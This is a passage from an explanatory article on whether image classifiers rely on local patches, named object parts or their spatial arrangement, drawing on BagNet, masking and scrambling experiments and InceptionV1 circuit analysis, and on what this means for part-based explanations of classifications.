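# Whether image classifiers use local features, object parts or whole configurations, and what this means for explanations by parts

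## What parts, local features and configuration are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one class from a fixed list, such as "bicycle", "flamingo" or "typewriter". Since the early 2010s most image classifiers have been neural networks. Engineers supply labelled photographs and a training procedure that sets millions of numerical weights, but nobody specifies which features of a bicycle should count. Researchers have to find out by experiment what a trained classifier uses, and they disagree about the answer. This matters for a popular way of explaining classifications by naming parts of the object, such as saying that the network classified an image as "bicycle" because of the wheels.

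A classifier could recognise a bicycle in a photograph in three ways. It could detect small patches of tyre, spoke and chain wherever they occur and add up how strongly each is associated with bicycles. It could detect two wheels, a frame and a handlebar, and respond only if they are in the right places. Or it could respond to the bicycle as a whole, without treating a wheel as a separate thing at any stage. All three methods would give the label "bicycle" for most ordinary photographs of bicycles, so accuracy on such photographs does little to show which one a classifier uses.

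### Size, kind and combination

Each of these accounts combines answers to three questions. The answers can vary separately, so the accounts do not fit on one scale from small features to large ones.

The features a classifier uses can differ in size, meaning how much of the image has to be in view before the feature shows. They can also differ in kind. A feature may be a surface texture, a piece of contour, or something people have a word for. Size does not determine kind, since a patch 30 pixels wide may contain only tyre tread, the curve of a rim, or, if the bicycle is far away, an entire wheel. Classifiers can also combine features in different ways. A classifier may add up the features' separate contributions, or the effect of one feature may depend on what else is in the image and where it is.

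A classifier could combine local features, parts and configuration in unusual ways. It could use small patches of texture and still depend on how they fit together, as a person does with a jigsaw puzzle. Another classifier could detect whole parts, such as wheels and frames, and add up these detections regardless of where the parts are in the image.

| Term | Meaning | In the bicycle photograph |
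|---|---|---|
| Local feature | A pattern that one small patch of the image is enough to show | Two spokes crossing |
| Part | A region of the object that people have a name for | A wheel, the saddle |
| Texture | A repeating surface pattern that survives when small patches change places | Tyre tread, the weave of a basket |
| Local shape | The contours within a small region | The bend of a brake lever |
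| Global shape | The outline and overall form of the whole object | The bicycle's silhouette |
| Configuration | The spatial arrangement of the parts | Wheels side by side, saddle above the frame |

The boundaries between these terms are not sharp. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) defines shape, texture and colour by the image transformations that suppress each of them. It acknowledges that the separation is imperfect, because suppressing texture can leave traces that people still perceive as texture, and suppressing shape leaves some shape cues.

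### From pixels to a class score

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. For each image, a network produces one score per class, called a logit. A final function, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, but equal increases in a logit don't produce equal increases in probability. If "bicycle" and one other class are both at 50% and the logit for "bicycle" rises by 2, its probability rises to 88%; a further rise of 2 adds only another 10 points. Researchers therefore look at logits when they want to know whether evidence is additive. For accuracy, they often report the top-5 figure, which is the share of images for which the right class is among the five highest scores; random guessing would reach 0.5%.

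In a convolutional network, the dominant design of the 2010s, a layer slides a small grid of weights (a kernel, often 3 by 3) across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The weights are the same everywhere, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge does so in any corner. The next layer repeats the operation on the results, and each of its units therefore depends on a wider region of the image. The region that can affect a given unit is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

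$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the kernel width in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the kernel in layer $i$ moves at each step. Three layers with kernels of width 3 and stride 1 give a field 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has stride 2 instead, the field is 11 pixels wide. Fields are much larger in deep networks. Araujo and colleagues compute widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, three widely used convolutional networks. ImageNet classifiers commonly take images 224 pixels wide, so a late unit in either ResNet can have the whole image in its field.

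The last convolutional layer of a ResNet still has a spatial layout. For a 224-pixel image ResNet-50 ends with a 7 by 7 grid of positions, and at each position $p$ there is a list of feature values $f_p$. Global average pooling takes the mean of these lists over all $N$ positions, and a linear classifier with weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ turns the mean into the logit $z_c$ for class $c$. Averaging and weighting can change places without altering the result:

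$$z_c = b_c + w_c\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} f_p = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c\cdot f_p$$

So the logit is always an average of evidence from separate positions. Averaging discards where each piece came from, which means any sensitivity to arrangement has to arise before the pooling. If each $f_p$ depended only on a small patch, the ResNet would merely add up local evidence. But in an ordinary ResNet the receptive field behind each position can span the image, so $f_p$ can depend on more than a small patch.

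A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, the patch token. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224-pixel image gives 14 by 14, or 196, tokens. The network adds a code for each patch's position, because it would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. Each layer then updates the tokens through self-attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value from every token. The better the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$, and token $i$ receives the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. Since the weights depend on content, a token for a piece of wheel can take much of its information from another wheel at the far side of the image and almost none from the wall in between. Many models add another vector, the class token, which gathers information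 from the patches in the same way, and compute the logits from it.

### Access to the whole image and use of it

If a network has a receptive field 33 pixels wide and only averages the evidence from each patch, the distance between a wheel and a saddle 100 pixels away cannot affect the logit. A large receptive field makes it possible to use configuration, but does not mean that the network uses it.

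The pixels in a unit's receptive field affect its output very unequally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. Pixels at the centre have more paths through the layers to the unit than pixels at the rim, and in the simple networks analysed, influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian bell curve. As the number of layers $n$ grows, the theoretical field widens in proportion to $n$, but the effective field, where influence is not negligible, widens only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. In a ResNet for labelling the regions of street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and about 150 after. The derivative measures the effect of tiny changes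 to single pixels, so it may understate the effect of a large change near the rim. Even so, these results are a good reason to distrust the theoretical width as a guide to what a unit uses.

Even equal influence from every pixel would not show that a unit is sensitive to configuration. A unit could add up the amount of tyre texture on the left, the amount on the right, and the number of spokes anywhere. Its output would depend on the entire image but could be the same for a bicycle and a pile of bicycle parts.

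A comparison of two trained transformers shows the same thing in real networks. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other, for example. Their Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model recognises both objects; guessing among the nine categories would give just over 1%. They compared two models of the same size and patch width (ViT-B/16). The model trained on class labels had a top-1 accuracy of 76.35% on ImageNet and a CSS of 23.61%. The model trained to match images to text had nearly the same accuracy, 74.96%, but a CSS of 77.78%. Self-attention gives every token in both models access to every patch, so the gap must come from how the models learned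 to use that access during training.

### Counting visual words

The image classifiers that preceded deep learning show roughly how well a classifier can do without information about arrangement. Many of them used a method from text analysis called the bag of words, which represents a document by how often each word occurs and ignores word order. To adapt the method to images, an algorithm extracts local features from many training images and groups similar ones into clusters, each of which becomes a "visual word". The method then represents each image by how often each visual word occurs in it, and a conventional classifier learns to predict the class from these counts.

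In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) revive the bag-of-features idea with BagNet, a network that uses features from deep learning. They report that older models of this kind reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. That figure includes extensions such as Fisher vectors, which record more about each feature than a count. Even so, it means that a respectable score on ImageNet is no evidence of configural processing.

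If the classifier on top of the counts is linear, every occurrence of a given visual word shifts the logit by the same amount, whatever else is in the image. The effect of changing several regions together therefore equals the sum of their separate effects, a property called additivity. Brendel and Bethge use wheels to illustrate an odd consequence. An image of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the frame and saddle do not change how much evidence each wheel adds.

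A non-linear classifier on the same counts might give wheels full weight only when the image also contains frame tubes. This is an interaction, because the effects of the two features don't simply add, but the classifier still can't use their arrangement, since the counts don't record positions. Evidence that two regions interact is therefore not enough to show configural processing. To show that, an experimenter has to keep the contents fixed and change only their positions.

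### Configural processing in human vision

The word "configural" comes from research on human vision, especially face recognition. Maurer, Le Grand and Mondloch (2002) found that psychologists had applied it to any phenomenon that involves perceiving relations among features, and sorted the uses into three types. Sensitivity to first-order relations means noticing the basic layout of two eyes above a nose and the nose above a mouth. Sensitivity to second-order relations means noticing the distances within that layout, which differ from one face to the next. Holistic processing means perceiving the features together as a whole, which makes it hard to judge one of them alone.

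*Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition* (Tanaka and Farah, 1993) shows that people recognize parts of a face better within the whole face than in isolation. Twenty students learned names for computer-generated faces. In one test they had to pick Larry's nose out of two noses. In the other they had to pick Larry out of two faces that differed only in the nose, so the same difference separated the right answer from the wrong one in both tests. The students were correct 62% of the time with isolated parts and 73% with whole faces. When they had learned faces with scrambled features, this advantage disappeared, and they were correct 71% of the time with isolated parts and 64% with whole faces. Upside-down faces and houses gave no whole-object advantage either.

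Tanaka and Farah took this to mean that people store a face without separate representations of its parts. That reading was probably too strong. Piepers and Robbins (2012), in *A Review and Clarification of the Terms “holistic,” “configural,” and “relational”*, point to evidence that people also use individual facial features, and favour a model in which part-based and holistic processing run in parallel. Faces are also not the only things people process holistically. Curby (2026), in *Breakdown of holistic face processing with vertical displacement*, had people compare the top halves of line patterns while ignoring the bottom halves. The bottom halves interfered, as they do with faces, and the interference weakened when a gap separated the halves.

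According to Piepers and Robbins, psychologists generally hold that people rely on parts to recognise most objects other than faces. People may still be sensitive to layout, since someone who recognises a bicycle by its wheels and frame may need them to be in the right places. In work on classifiers, Doshi and colleagues define configural processing broadly enough to include this case, as any computation in which the precise arrangement of parts affects how an object appears or what it is taken to be. Their test with rearranged patches measures sensitivity to something close to first-order relations, so a network could pass it and still be insensitive to the fine spacing that distinguishes one face from another.

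### What an explanation by parts commits itself to

A concept explanation accounts for a classification using features that people understand, and gives the importance of each. "Bicycle, because of the wheels" is a minimal example, and several methods produce longer ones automatically. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computed. It can be plausible without being faithful, because wheels are a plausible reason for calling almost any bicycle a bicycle, even if the network didn't use them.

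A plausible explanation can be unfaithful if it is wrong about the size or kind of features the network uses, or about how the network combines them. If the network responds to patches of tread a few dozen pixels wide, a heat map that highlights the wheels is correct about the location, but the word "wheel" is wrong about the size and kind of the feature. A tractor tyre or a rubber mat might produce the same response, which a user who relied on the explanation would not expect.

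How a network combines parts affects what it means to say that it classified an image as a bicycle because of the wheels. Suppose the logit for "bicycle" is 10 for the full photograph, 4 with the wheels masked, 4 with the frame masked, and 2 with both masked. Masking the wheels lowers the logit by 6 when the frame is visible but by only 2 when it is masked. If the network were additive, the two drops would be equal, and that number would be the wheels' contribution. Because the wheels and frame interact, the wheels have no single contribution, and a method that gives them one importance score must use 6, 2 or some average of the two.

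## The view that classifiers add up evidence from small patches

On the simplest account, a network recognises a bicycle by adding up evidence from many small patches of the image. Brendel and Bethge argued for this view in 2019. They built BagNet, a classifier that can only work this way, and it recognised ImageNet photographs better than AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning standard after 2012. They then compared BagNet with more accurate networks in common use and concluded that many of these work in a similar way, at least in part.

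On this view, networks rely on small patches because training on ImageNet only requires them to produce the right label. If a cat's fur and eyes are enough for that, nothing in the training pushes a network to learn how the cat's parts fit together, even if its receptive fields would allow it to. Deep networks may then be closer to the older bag-of-features classifiers than their accuracy suggests. They are much better at finding weak statistical regularities in small regions, but they may not combine them in a fundamentally new way. The view could also explain why networks trained on photographs do badly on cartoons, which lack the familiar local patterns.

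### How BagNet computes a score

BagNet is a ResNet-50 that uses 1×1 convolutions in place of most of the 3×3 ones. A 1×1 kernel combines the feature values at a single position, so it does not widen the receptive field. This substitution, together with a few changes of stride, reduces the receptive field of the top-level units from 483 pixels to 33 in BagNet-33, 17 in BagNet-17 and 9 in BagNet-9. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the area of a 224-pixel image. Brendel and Bethge explain alongside their published code that the network takes the whole image as input, and that the small receptive fields have the same effect as splitting it into patches.

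The computation then has three steps:

1. For each patch, the network produces a list of 2,048 feature values.
2. A linear classifier turns this list into one score per class. The scores for one class, laid out by position, form a heatmap of the evidence for that class.
3. The network averages each heatmap over the image to get the logit.

An ordinary ResNet averages evidence over positions too, but in BagNet the evidence at each position cannot depend on anything outside a small patch.

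Suppose an image consists of four patches whose evidence for "bicycle" is 6, 4, 0 and −2. The logit is the average, 2, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. Setting the first patch's evidence to zero lowers the logit by 1.5, and doing the same to the second lowers it by 1.0. Setting both to zero lowers it by 2.5, the sum of the separate effects. In a real BagNet the patches overlap, so cutting up a photograph and rearranging the pieces also creates new patches along the seams, though the example holds exactly away from them.

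With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6%, while the bag-of-features models that preceded deep learning reached at most 75%. BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, the network it derives from, because it shrinks its internal feature maps less. It processes about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

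Brendel and Bethge also tested how much the exact size of each patch's score matters. They replaced every score above a threshold with one and every other score with zero, so that the logit depended only on how many patches counted as evidence for the class. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4% of the original. BagNet-33 can therefore classify most ImageNet photographs by doing little more than counting the patches that favor each class.

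### What the patches contain

Because every patch has its own score, Brendel and Bethge could search the ImageNet validation photographs for the patches with the most evidence for a given class. Some of these patches came from photographs of that class, and the rest, which came from photographs of something else, show what the network is likely to confuse with it.

BagNet often recognised the tench, a large freshwater fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers tend to hold the fish up like a trophy, so hands are a good predictor of the label "tench" in ImageNet. The network recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and text on T-shirts and websites also scored highly for that class. Patches that scored highly for "flamingo" showed beaks, which storks also have. For "groom", the strongest evidence was the place where a suit meets a neck, which also appears in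 many photographs of other people.

An explanation such as "tench, because of the fins and the body" would be plausible but often wrong, and a BagNet heatmap would show the mistake, because the fingers holding the fish would have high scores. A BagNet's heatmap shows exactly where the evidence came from, since the logit is the average of the heatmap's scores. Later designers of self-explaining classifiers have used this property.

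The heatmap shows where the evidence is but doesn't identify it. Brendel and Bethge chose the labels "fingers" and "beak" by looking at the seven highest-scoring patches in each group, and a person may see a finger where the network responds to a pale stripe on green. The highest-scoring patches also may not contribute most to the logit, because it averages all patches and many moderate scores can outweigh a few extreme ones. Brendel and Bethge themselves believe that networks rely on many weak regularities. If so, the strongest patches show only part of the evidence.

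In ten randomly chosen test photographs, most of BagNet's evidence for the predicted class lay on or around the object, including the eyes and legs of animals and the glowing borders of a carved pumpkin. Little of it lay on the background, such as the forest behind a deer. So a classifier with no information about how the patches are arranged can produce heatmaps that look as though it has found the object and its parts.

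Brendel and Bethge also looked at photographs that both BagNet-33 and VGG-16 misclassified. One showed a cleaver, which BagNet labelled "Granny Smith" because the edges of green cucumber pieces looked like the edge of an apple. Another showed a miniskirt, and prominent lettering led to the label "book jacket". These mistakes make sense when the image is judged patch by patch. However, the heatmaps show only how BagNet arrived at its labels, so VGG-16 may have made its mistakes for different reasons.

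### Similar scores and similar errors

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, convolutional networks with much larger receptive fields, to find out whether ordinary networks work in the same way. They had no accepted measure of how much two networks' strategies differ, so they used several partial ones.

The logits of VGG-16 correlated with those of BagNet-9 at 0.70, BagNet-17 at 0.79 and BagNet-33 at 0.88. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint, because it does not show how the scores were produced. Some of the correlation must come from the shared labels, since two classifiers trained on the same labels will both tend to give "bicycle" a high logit for photographs of bicycles, whatever features they use. The correlation also rises with patch size, which suggests that 9-pixel or 17-pixel features do not capture everything VGG-16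 uses.

They also plotted the top-5 accuracy of BagNet-33 on each ImageNet class against that of the other networks, and found that the networks had difficulty with much the same classes. But classes can be difficult for reasons that have nothing to do with strategy, such as ambiguous labels or small objects. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, argue for comparing errors image by image instead. They count how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image ($c_{obs}$) and correct this for the agreement expected by chance ($c_{exp}$):

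$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Suppose two networks each classify 40 out of 50 flamingo photographs correctly. A plot of accuracy by class shows perfect agreement between them, whether or not they fail on the same photographs. If they fail on the same ten, $\kappa$ is 1. If they have no failures in common, they agree on only 30 of the 50, fewer than the 34 expected by chance, and $\kappa$ is −0.25.

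Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar errors on individual images are necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient, since two sorting algorithms can return identical lists by different steps. They compared sixteen standard ImageNet networks on line drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The networks agreed with one another more than people did, regardless of architecture. This gives some support to the idea that convolutional networks of that period shared a strategy. It also makes error patterns a poor way to distinguish these networks, and VGG-16 and the ResNets did differ in other tests.

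### Texturised photographs

A BagNet's logit hardly depends on where the patches are. To test whether an ordinary network behaves similarly, one can scramble the features in a photograph and check whether the network still classifies it correctly. Cutting up the image breaks some features and creates new edges, so Brendel and Bethge instead used a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with the same feature statistics as the original.

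The algorithm runs the original photograph through a network and records the responses $F_{im}$ of each feature channel $i$ at each position $m$. For every pair of channels, it then computes

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records which features tend to occur together. If channel $i$ responds to spokes and channel $j$ to tyre rubber, $G_{ij}$ is large when both respond at the same positions, wherever in the image those positions are. The algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image's Gram matrices, taken from several layers, match those of the photograph.

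VGG-16 classified 90.1% of the original photographs correctly and 79.4% of the texturised ones. Brendel and Bethge say that people find the texturised images much harder, but they give no figure for human accuracy. They conclude that VGG-16 relies on statistics of local features, unlike humans, who integrate global shape.

A loss of less than 11 points is strong evidence that VGG-16 can do without the overall layout of most objects, but weaker evidence that small patches are enough. The Gram matrix sums over positions, but each response in a late layer already depends on a large region of the image. A texturised bicycle could therefore contain large scattered pieces, such as intact wheels or a wheel still attached to part of the frame. The algorithm also matches statistics of VGG features, and the network under test is a VGG. The new images therefore preserve what such a network responds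 to, and may lose features that matter more to people or to other networks.

*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to equate what survives the procedure with texture as people see it. The study computed Gram matrices for 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "woven". It then grouped the images by the similarity of their Gram matrices and measured how much information the groups gave about the human categories. The best of twelve networks gave about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5. The textures generated from different networks also varied in quality.

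Brendel and Bethge could not run the test properly on ResNets or DenseNets, because the synthesis algorithm does not work well with them. Nobody fully understood why in 2019, but Brendel and Bethge suggested that these networks might respond to relations between distant parts of the image, which would count against the view that the networks add up local evidence.

Later work makes this explanation unlikely, at least for ResNets. *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (Wang, Li and Vasconcelos, 2021) studied a closely related use of Gram matrices, in which an algorithm redraws one image in the style of another. ResNet-50 gave poor results even with random weights, before it had learned anything about objects. An untrained VGG did much better, so the cause was in the architecture. A ResNet has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so a large value can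 keep growing from layer to layer until a few channels dominate the Gram matrices. The algorithm then reproduces a few patterns and neglects the rest.

Wang and colleagues confirmed this by removing the shortcuts from ResNet-50, which greatly improved the generated images, and by adding shortcuts to a network resembling VGG, which ruined them. Smoothing the feature values before computing the Gram matrices also restored most of the lost image quality without changing the network. So the failure of texturisation is very weak evidence about whether a trained ResNet uses configuration. Their results also don't show that ResNets behave like VGG-16, because they judged the quality of the generated images and did not test whether a ResNet still recognises a texturised object.

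### Masking distant patches

The most direct test concerns additivity. Let $z(x)$ be the logit for image $x$, and let each $\delta_i$ be a change to one region. For a BagNet with patches $q$ pixels wide,

$$z(x) - z\Big(x+\sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(z(x) - z(x+\delta_i)\big)$$

provided that the changed regions are more than $q$ pixels apart, so that no patch contains parts of two of them. The left side is the loss from making all the changes at once, and the right side is the total of the separate losses.

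Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and masked every second square in every second row by replacing it with its average colour. With 28-pixel squares, for example, a 224-pixel image has 64 squares, and the procedure masks 16. They measured the loss with each of these squares masked alone and with all of them masked together, repeated this over many images, and computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation. They then varied the size of the squares, which also changed the distance between the masked regions.

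For VGG-16, the two sides agreed closely once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide. Brendel and Bethge infer that the network has few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart, even though its late units have receptive fields 212 pixels wide. This agreement is the best evidence for the patch view because it bears on how the network combines evidence, not only on whether it ends up with similar labels.

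However, a high correlation does not prove that a network is additive. In the earlier example, masking the first two patches separately caused losses of 1.5 and 1.0, so an additive network loses 2.5 when both are masked. Suppose another network loses only 1.8, because each patch partly makes up for the absence of the other. The joint loss is then 72% of the sum. If it were 72% in every image, the joint loss and the sum would still correlate perfectly, although the network would not be additive for any image. A constant difference between the two would not lower the correlation either. A correlation below 1 does prove that a network is not additive, because an additive network must score exactly 1.

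Differences between images can also raise the correlation. When a bicycle fills the frame and the network gives it a very high logit, masking a quarter of the image tends to lower the logit a lot, and so do many of the separate masks. When the bicycle is small, both drops tend to be small. The two drops will then rise and fall together across images even if there are substantial interactions within each image. Comparing the sizes of the drops image by image would be a stricter test.

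Brendel and Bethge report that interactions between distant regions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks, and they describe VGG-16 as particularly close to a bag-of-features model. The simple version of the patch view, in which evidence from distant places just adds up, therefore fits VGG-16 much better than ResNet-152 or DenseNet-169. Interactions alone do not show that a network is sensitive to layout, because they could also come from, for example, a ceiling on the total amount of evidence for wheels.

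### Masking the patches that matter to BagNet

In the last test, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of a photograph to hide from the other networks. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels with the most evidence, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the probability each network still gave to its original prediction. For comparison, they also chose squares with four attribution methods, which estimate each pixel's importance from the tested network's inner workings. DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal responses with those to a reference image, did best of the four.

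| Network under test | Probability left after masking by DeepLIFT | By BagNet-9 | By BagNet-17 | By BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

A lower number means that the masked regions mattered more. BagNet's heatmaps did better than DeepLIFT in every case except BagNet-33 on VGG-16, even though BagNet had no access to the network under test. This shows that the regions with the most local evidence are also important to ordinary networks.

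This result doesn't show how those networks use the regions. Hiding a flamingo's beak would hurt the performance of a network that adds up beak-like patches, but also of one that relies on the beak being in the right place on the head. Part of BagNet's advantage may also come from weaknesses in the attribution methods. A good map of where the objects are would outperform a poor attribution method, even if the network that produced the map worked quite differently from the one being explained.

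The differences between the rows suggest the same conclusion as the interaction test. After masking by BagNet-17, VGG-16 gave a probability of 0.151 and ResNet-152 gave 0.371. Brendel and Bethge take this as a sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships. The deeper networks could also have been more confident before masking, or have more sources of evidence for the same class, so that their probability falls less when an eighth of the image is lost. A network that added up local evidence from many more features would be this robust even if it were insensitive to layout.

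### Whether networks use only what would be enough

BagNet's accuracy shows that local features are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, but a network given the whole image may use other features too. A person can recognise a bicycle from a close-up of the chain and still use its overall shape when the whole bicycle is visible. BagNet-33 also leaves the correct class out of its top five predictions for 12.4% of photographs, and more accurate networks may classify some of these correctly by using more than local features.

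A later paper, *CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022), offers broader support for the patch view. It identifies a weakness in BagNet: training corrects only the averaged prediction, so it does not determine what label the network gives each patch. The paper's method trains standard convolutional networks to assign every patch to the class of the photograph it came from. The paper also presents heatmaps from conventionally trained networks as evidence that they learn to label patches without being explicitly trained to. If this is right, ordinary networks have the local evidence that the patch view requires. They could still combine it with information about layout, and heatmaps alone cannot rule this out.

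Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested the inference more directly. They trained networks like BagNet, with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. They then froze each network's weights and trained a second network on top of it that could combine features from across the image. If arrangement is irrelevant, the second network should add little, and it should do just as well when it receives the features in scrambled positions. Scrambling the features inside the network avoids the artificial edges created by cutting up a photograph.

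Farahat and colleagues ran their tests on ImageNet, on a set of animal photographs with 50 classes, and on a set of black-and-white sketches with 125 classes. For the sketches, the second network greatly improved on frozen networks with small receptive fields. For the two sets of photographs the improvement was fairly small, as the patch view would predict, but it disappeared when the features were scrambled in a fixed way throughout training. A control network of the same kind that could not combine neighbouring positions also gained very little. The improvement therefore depended on combining features in their proper places, not just on adding layers.

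Results varied widely between classes. Farahat and colleagues trained the combined network on features in their normal positions, then scrambled them at test time. For each class, they divided the F1 score after scrambling by the score before. (F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms.) With 11-pixel features, the ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 across the ImageNet classes that the network had recognised reliably. Scores for zebras, brain coral and rapeseed fields held up well, but those for water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts did not. Among the animal photographs, the ratio ranged only from 0.61 to 0.96. An average over ImageNet can therefore hide the difference between classes for which the patch view is almost right and classes for which it fails.

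Some of the drop could have occurred because the network had only ever received the features in order. Farahat and colleagues tested this by moving features only to neighbouring positions, which caused a much smaller drop, so the main cause was the loss of the larger arrangement. Their result shows that a network can use this arrangement, but they attached a second network specifically to combine the features. A standard ResNet trained in one piece may use the arrangement to a different extent.

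Farahat and colleagues' other results fit the patch view better. Some classes were very sensitive to scrambling, but only when the frozen features were small. Larger features identified the object well, and their arrangement mattered less. Even for the sketches, receptive fields larger than 47 pixels brought limited further improvement, and a 47-pixel square covers only 4 to 5% of the image. They conclude that convolutional networks use arrangement to build features of intermediate size, and they found no sign that the networks combine these into the global shape of an object. On this account, a network might depend on how spokes meet a rim but not on the distance between the two wheels.

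They also repeatedly cropped each correctly classified image, enlarging each crop to full size, to find the smallest piece that a network could still recognise. Networks with large receptive fields could recognise smaller pieces than networks with small ones. The network with 227-pixel fields could recognise a zebra from its face or its stripes. One explanation is that larger fields allow a network to learn more distinctive features, so that a single feature is enough to identify the object. The enlargement complicates the comparison because it makes fine details too large to fit within an 11-pixel field. But the result fits Brendel and Bethge's claim that networks with access to a whole object often classify it from a small piece.

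The internal features of the networks differed more than the correlation between BagNet-33 and VGG-16 might suggest. Farahat and colleagues compared which pairs of images each network represented as similar. The smaller a network's receptive field, the less these similarities matched those in the network with 227-pixel fields. The similarities in the 11-pixel and 227-pixel networks differed more for classes that were sensitive to scrambling. Networks can therefore agree on most labels while representing the images differently internally.

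Brendel and Bethge tested convolutional networks trained in the standard way of the late 2010s, before vision transformers came into use for image classification. Training methods for convolutional networks have also changed since then. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* compares a ResNet-50 trained with basic methods to one trained with a modern recipe, along with several other recent models. It reports that a number of the models with modern training rely more evenly on global shape, local shape, texture and colour. A ResNet-50 trained today may therefore resemble BagNet less than the one Brendel and Bethge tested.

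## The view that classifiers detect parts and respond to their layout

The main rival to the patch view is that convolutional networks use more than the intermediate-sized features that Farahat and colleagues found. On this view, early layers detect edges and curves, later units combine these into parts such as wheels and windows, and still later units respond to a car if its parts are in the right places.

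There is good reason to expect classifiers to detect parts and respond to their layout. Wheels vary less in appearance than whole vehicles do, and a network that distinguishes many kinds of vehicle can reuse one wheel detector for all of them. Convolution also makes layout easy to learn. A kernel has a separate weight for each position it covers, so training can give more weight to a wheel below its centre than to one above it.

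### The car detector in InceptionV1

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a network's weights. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual units of InceptionV1, a convolutional network for ImageNet also called GoogLeNet, and traced the connections between them. One unit in a middle-to-late layer responds to cars and takes input from earlier units that detect wheels and car windows. The weights on these inputs depend on position. Windows excite the car unit at the top of the area its kernel covers, and wheels excite it at the bottom.

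Let $a_k(p)$ be the response of earlier detector $k$ at position $p$, and let $W_k(d)$ be the weight on that detector at distance and direction $d$ from the kernel's centre. In simplified form, the car unit's response is

$$a_{\text{car}}(p)=\max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_k\sum_d W_k(d)\,a_k(p+d)\Big)$$

If the weights for wheels were the same at every $d$, the unit would respond equally to wheels anywhere under the kernel. Because they differ between top and bottom, the weights encode the rough layout of a car.

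Suppose, with invented numbers, that a window in the top half adds 2, a wheel in the bottom half adds 2, either one in the wrong half adds nothing, and $b$ is −3. An upright car gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. An upside-down car gives −3, and a wheel in the bottom half with no window above it gives 2 − 3 = −1. The maximum turns both into 0. The unit therefore responds to the arrangement, and the effect of the wheel depends on the window. The car can be anywhere in the photograph, because the same kernel slides across the whole image.

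Olah and colleagues found a more elaborate case in the units for dog heads. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues note that the network could have detected dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and they were surprised that training produced something more orderly. They also mention more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, so some of the evidence for a dog's head may not depend on which way it faces.

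These circuits show that a network trained on ImageNet can contain layout-sensitive detectors, but not how much such detectors contribute to the logits. In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, which makes its later influence hard to trace. Olah and colleagues tested their account of simpler units, the curve detectors, in seven ways, and set weights by hand to reproduce the detectors' behaviour, but they report no comparable tests of the car unit.

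### How many parts have a detector

Olah and colleagues picked circuits that illustrate their ideas, so the car unit doesn't show how common part detectors are. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tried to count them. They tested 105 parts from 16 object classes, using photographs in which annotators had marked the parts. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then retrained to detect objects.

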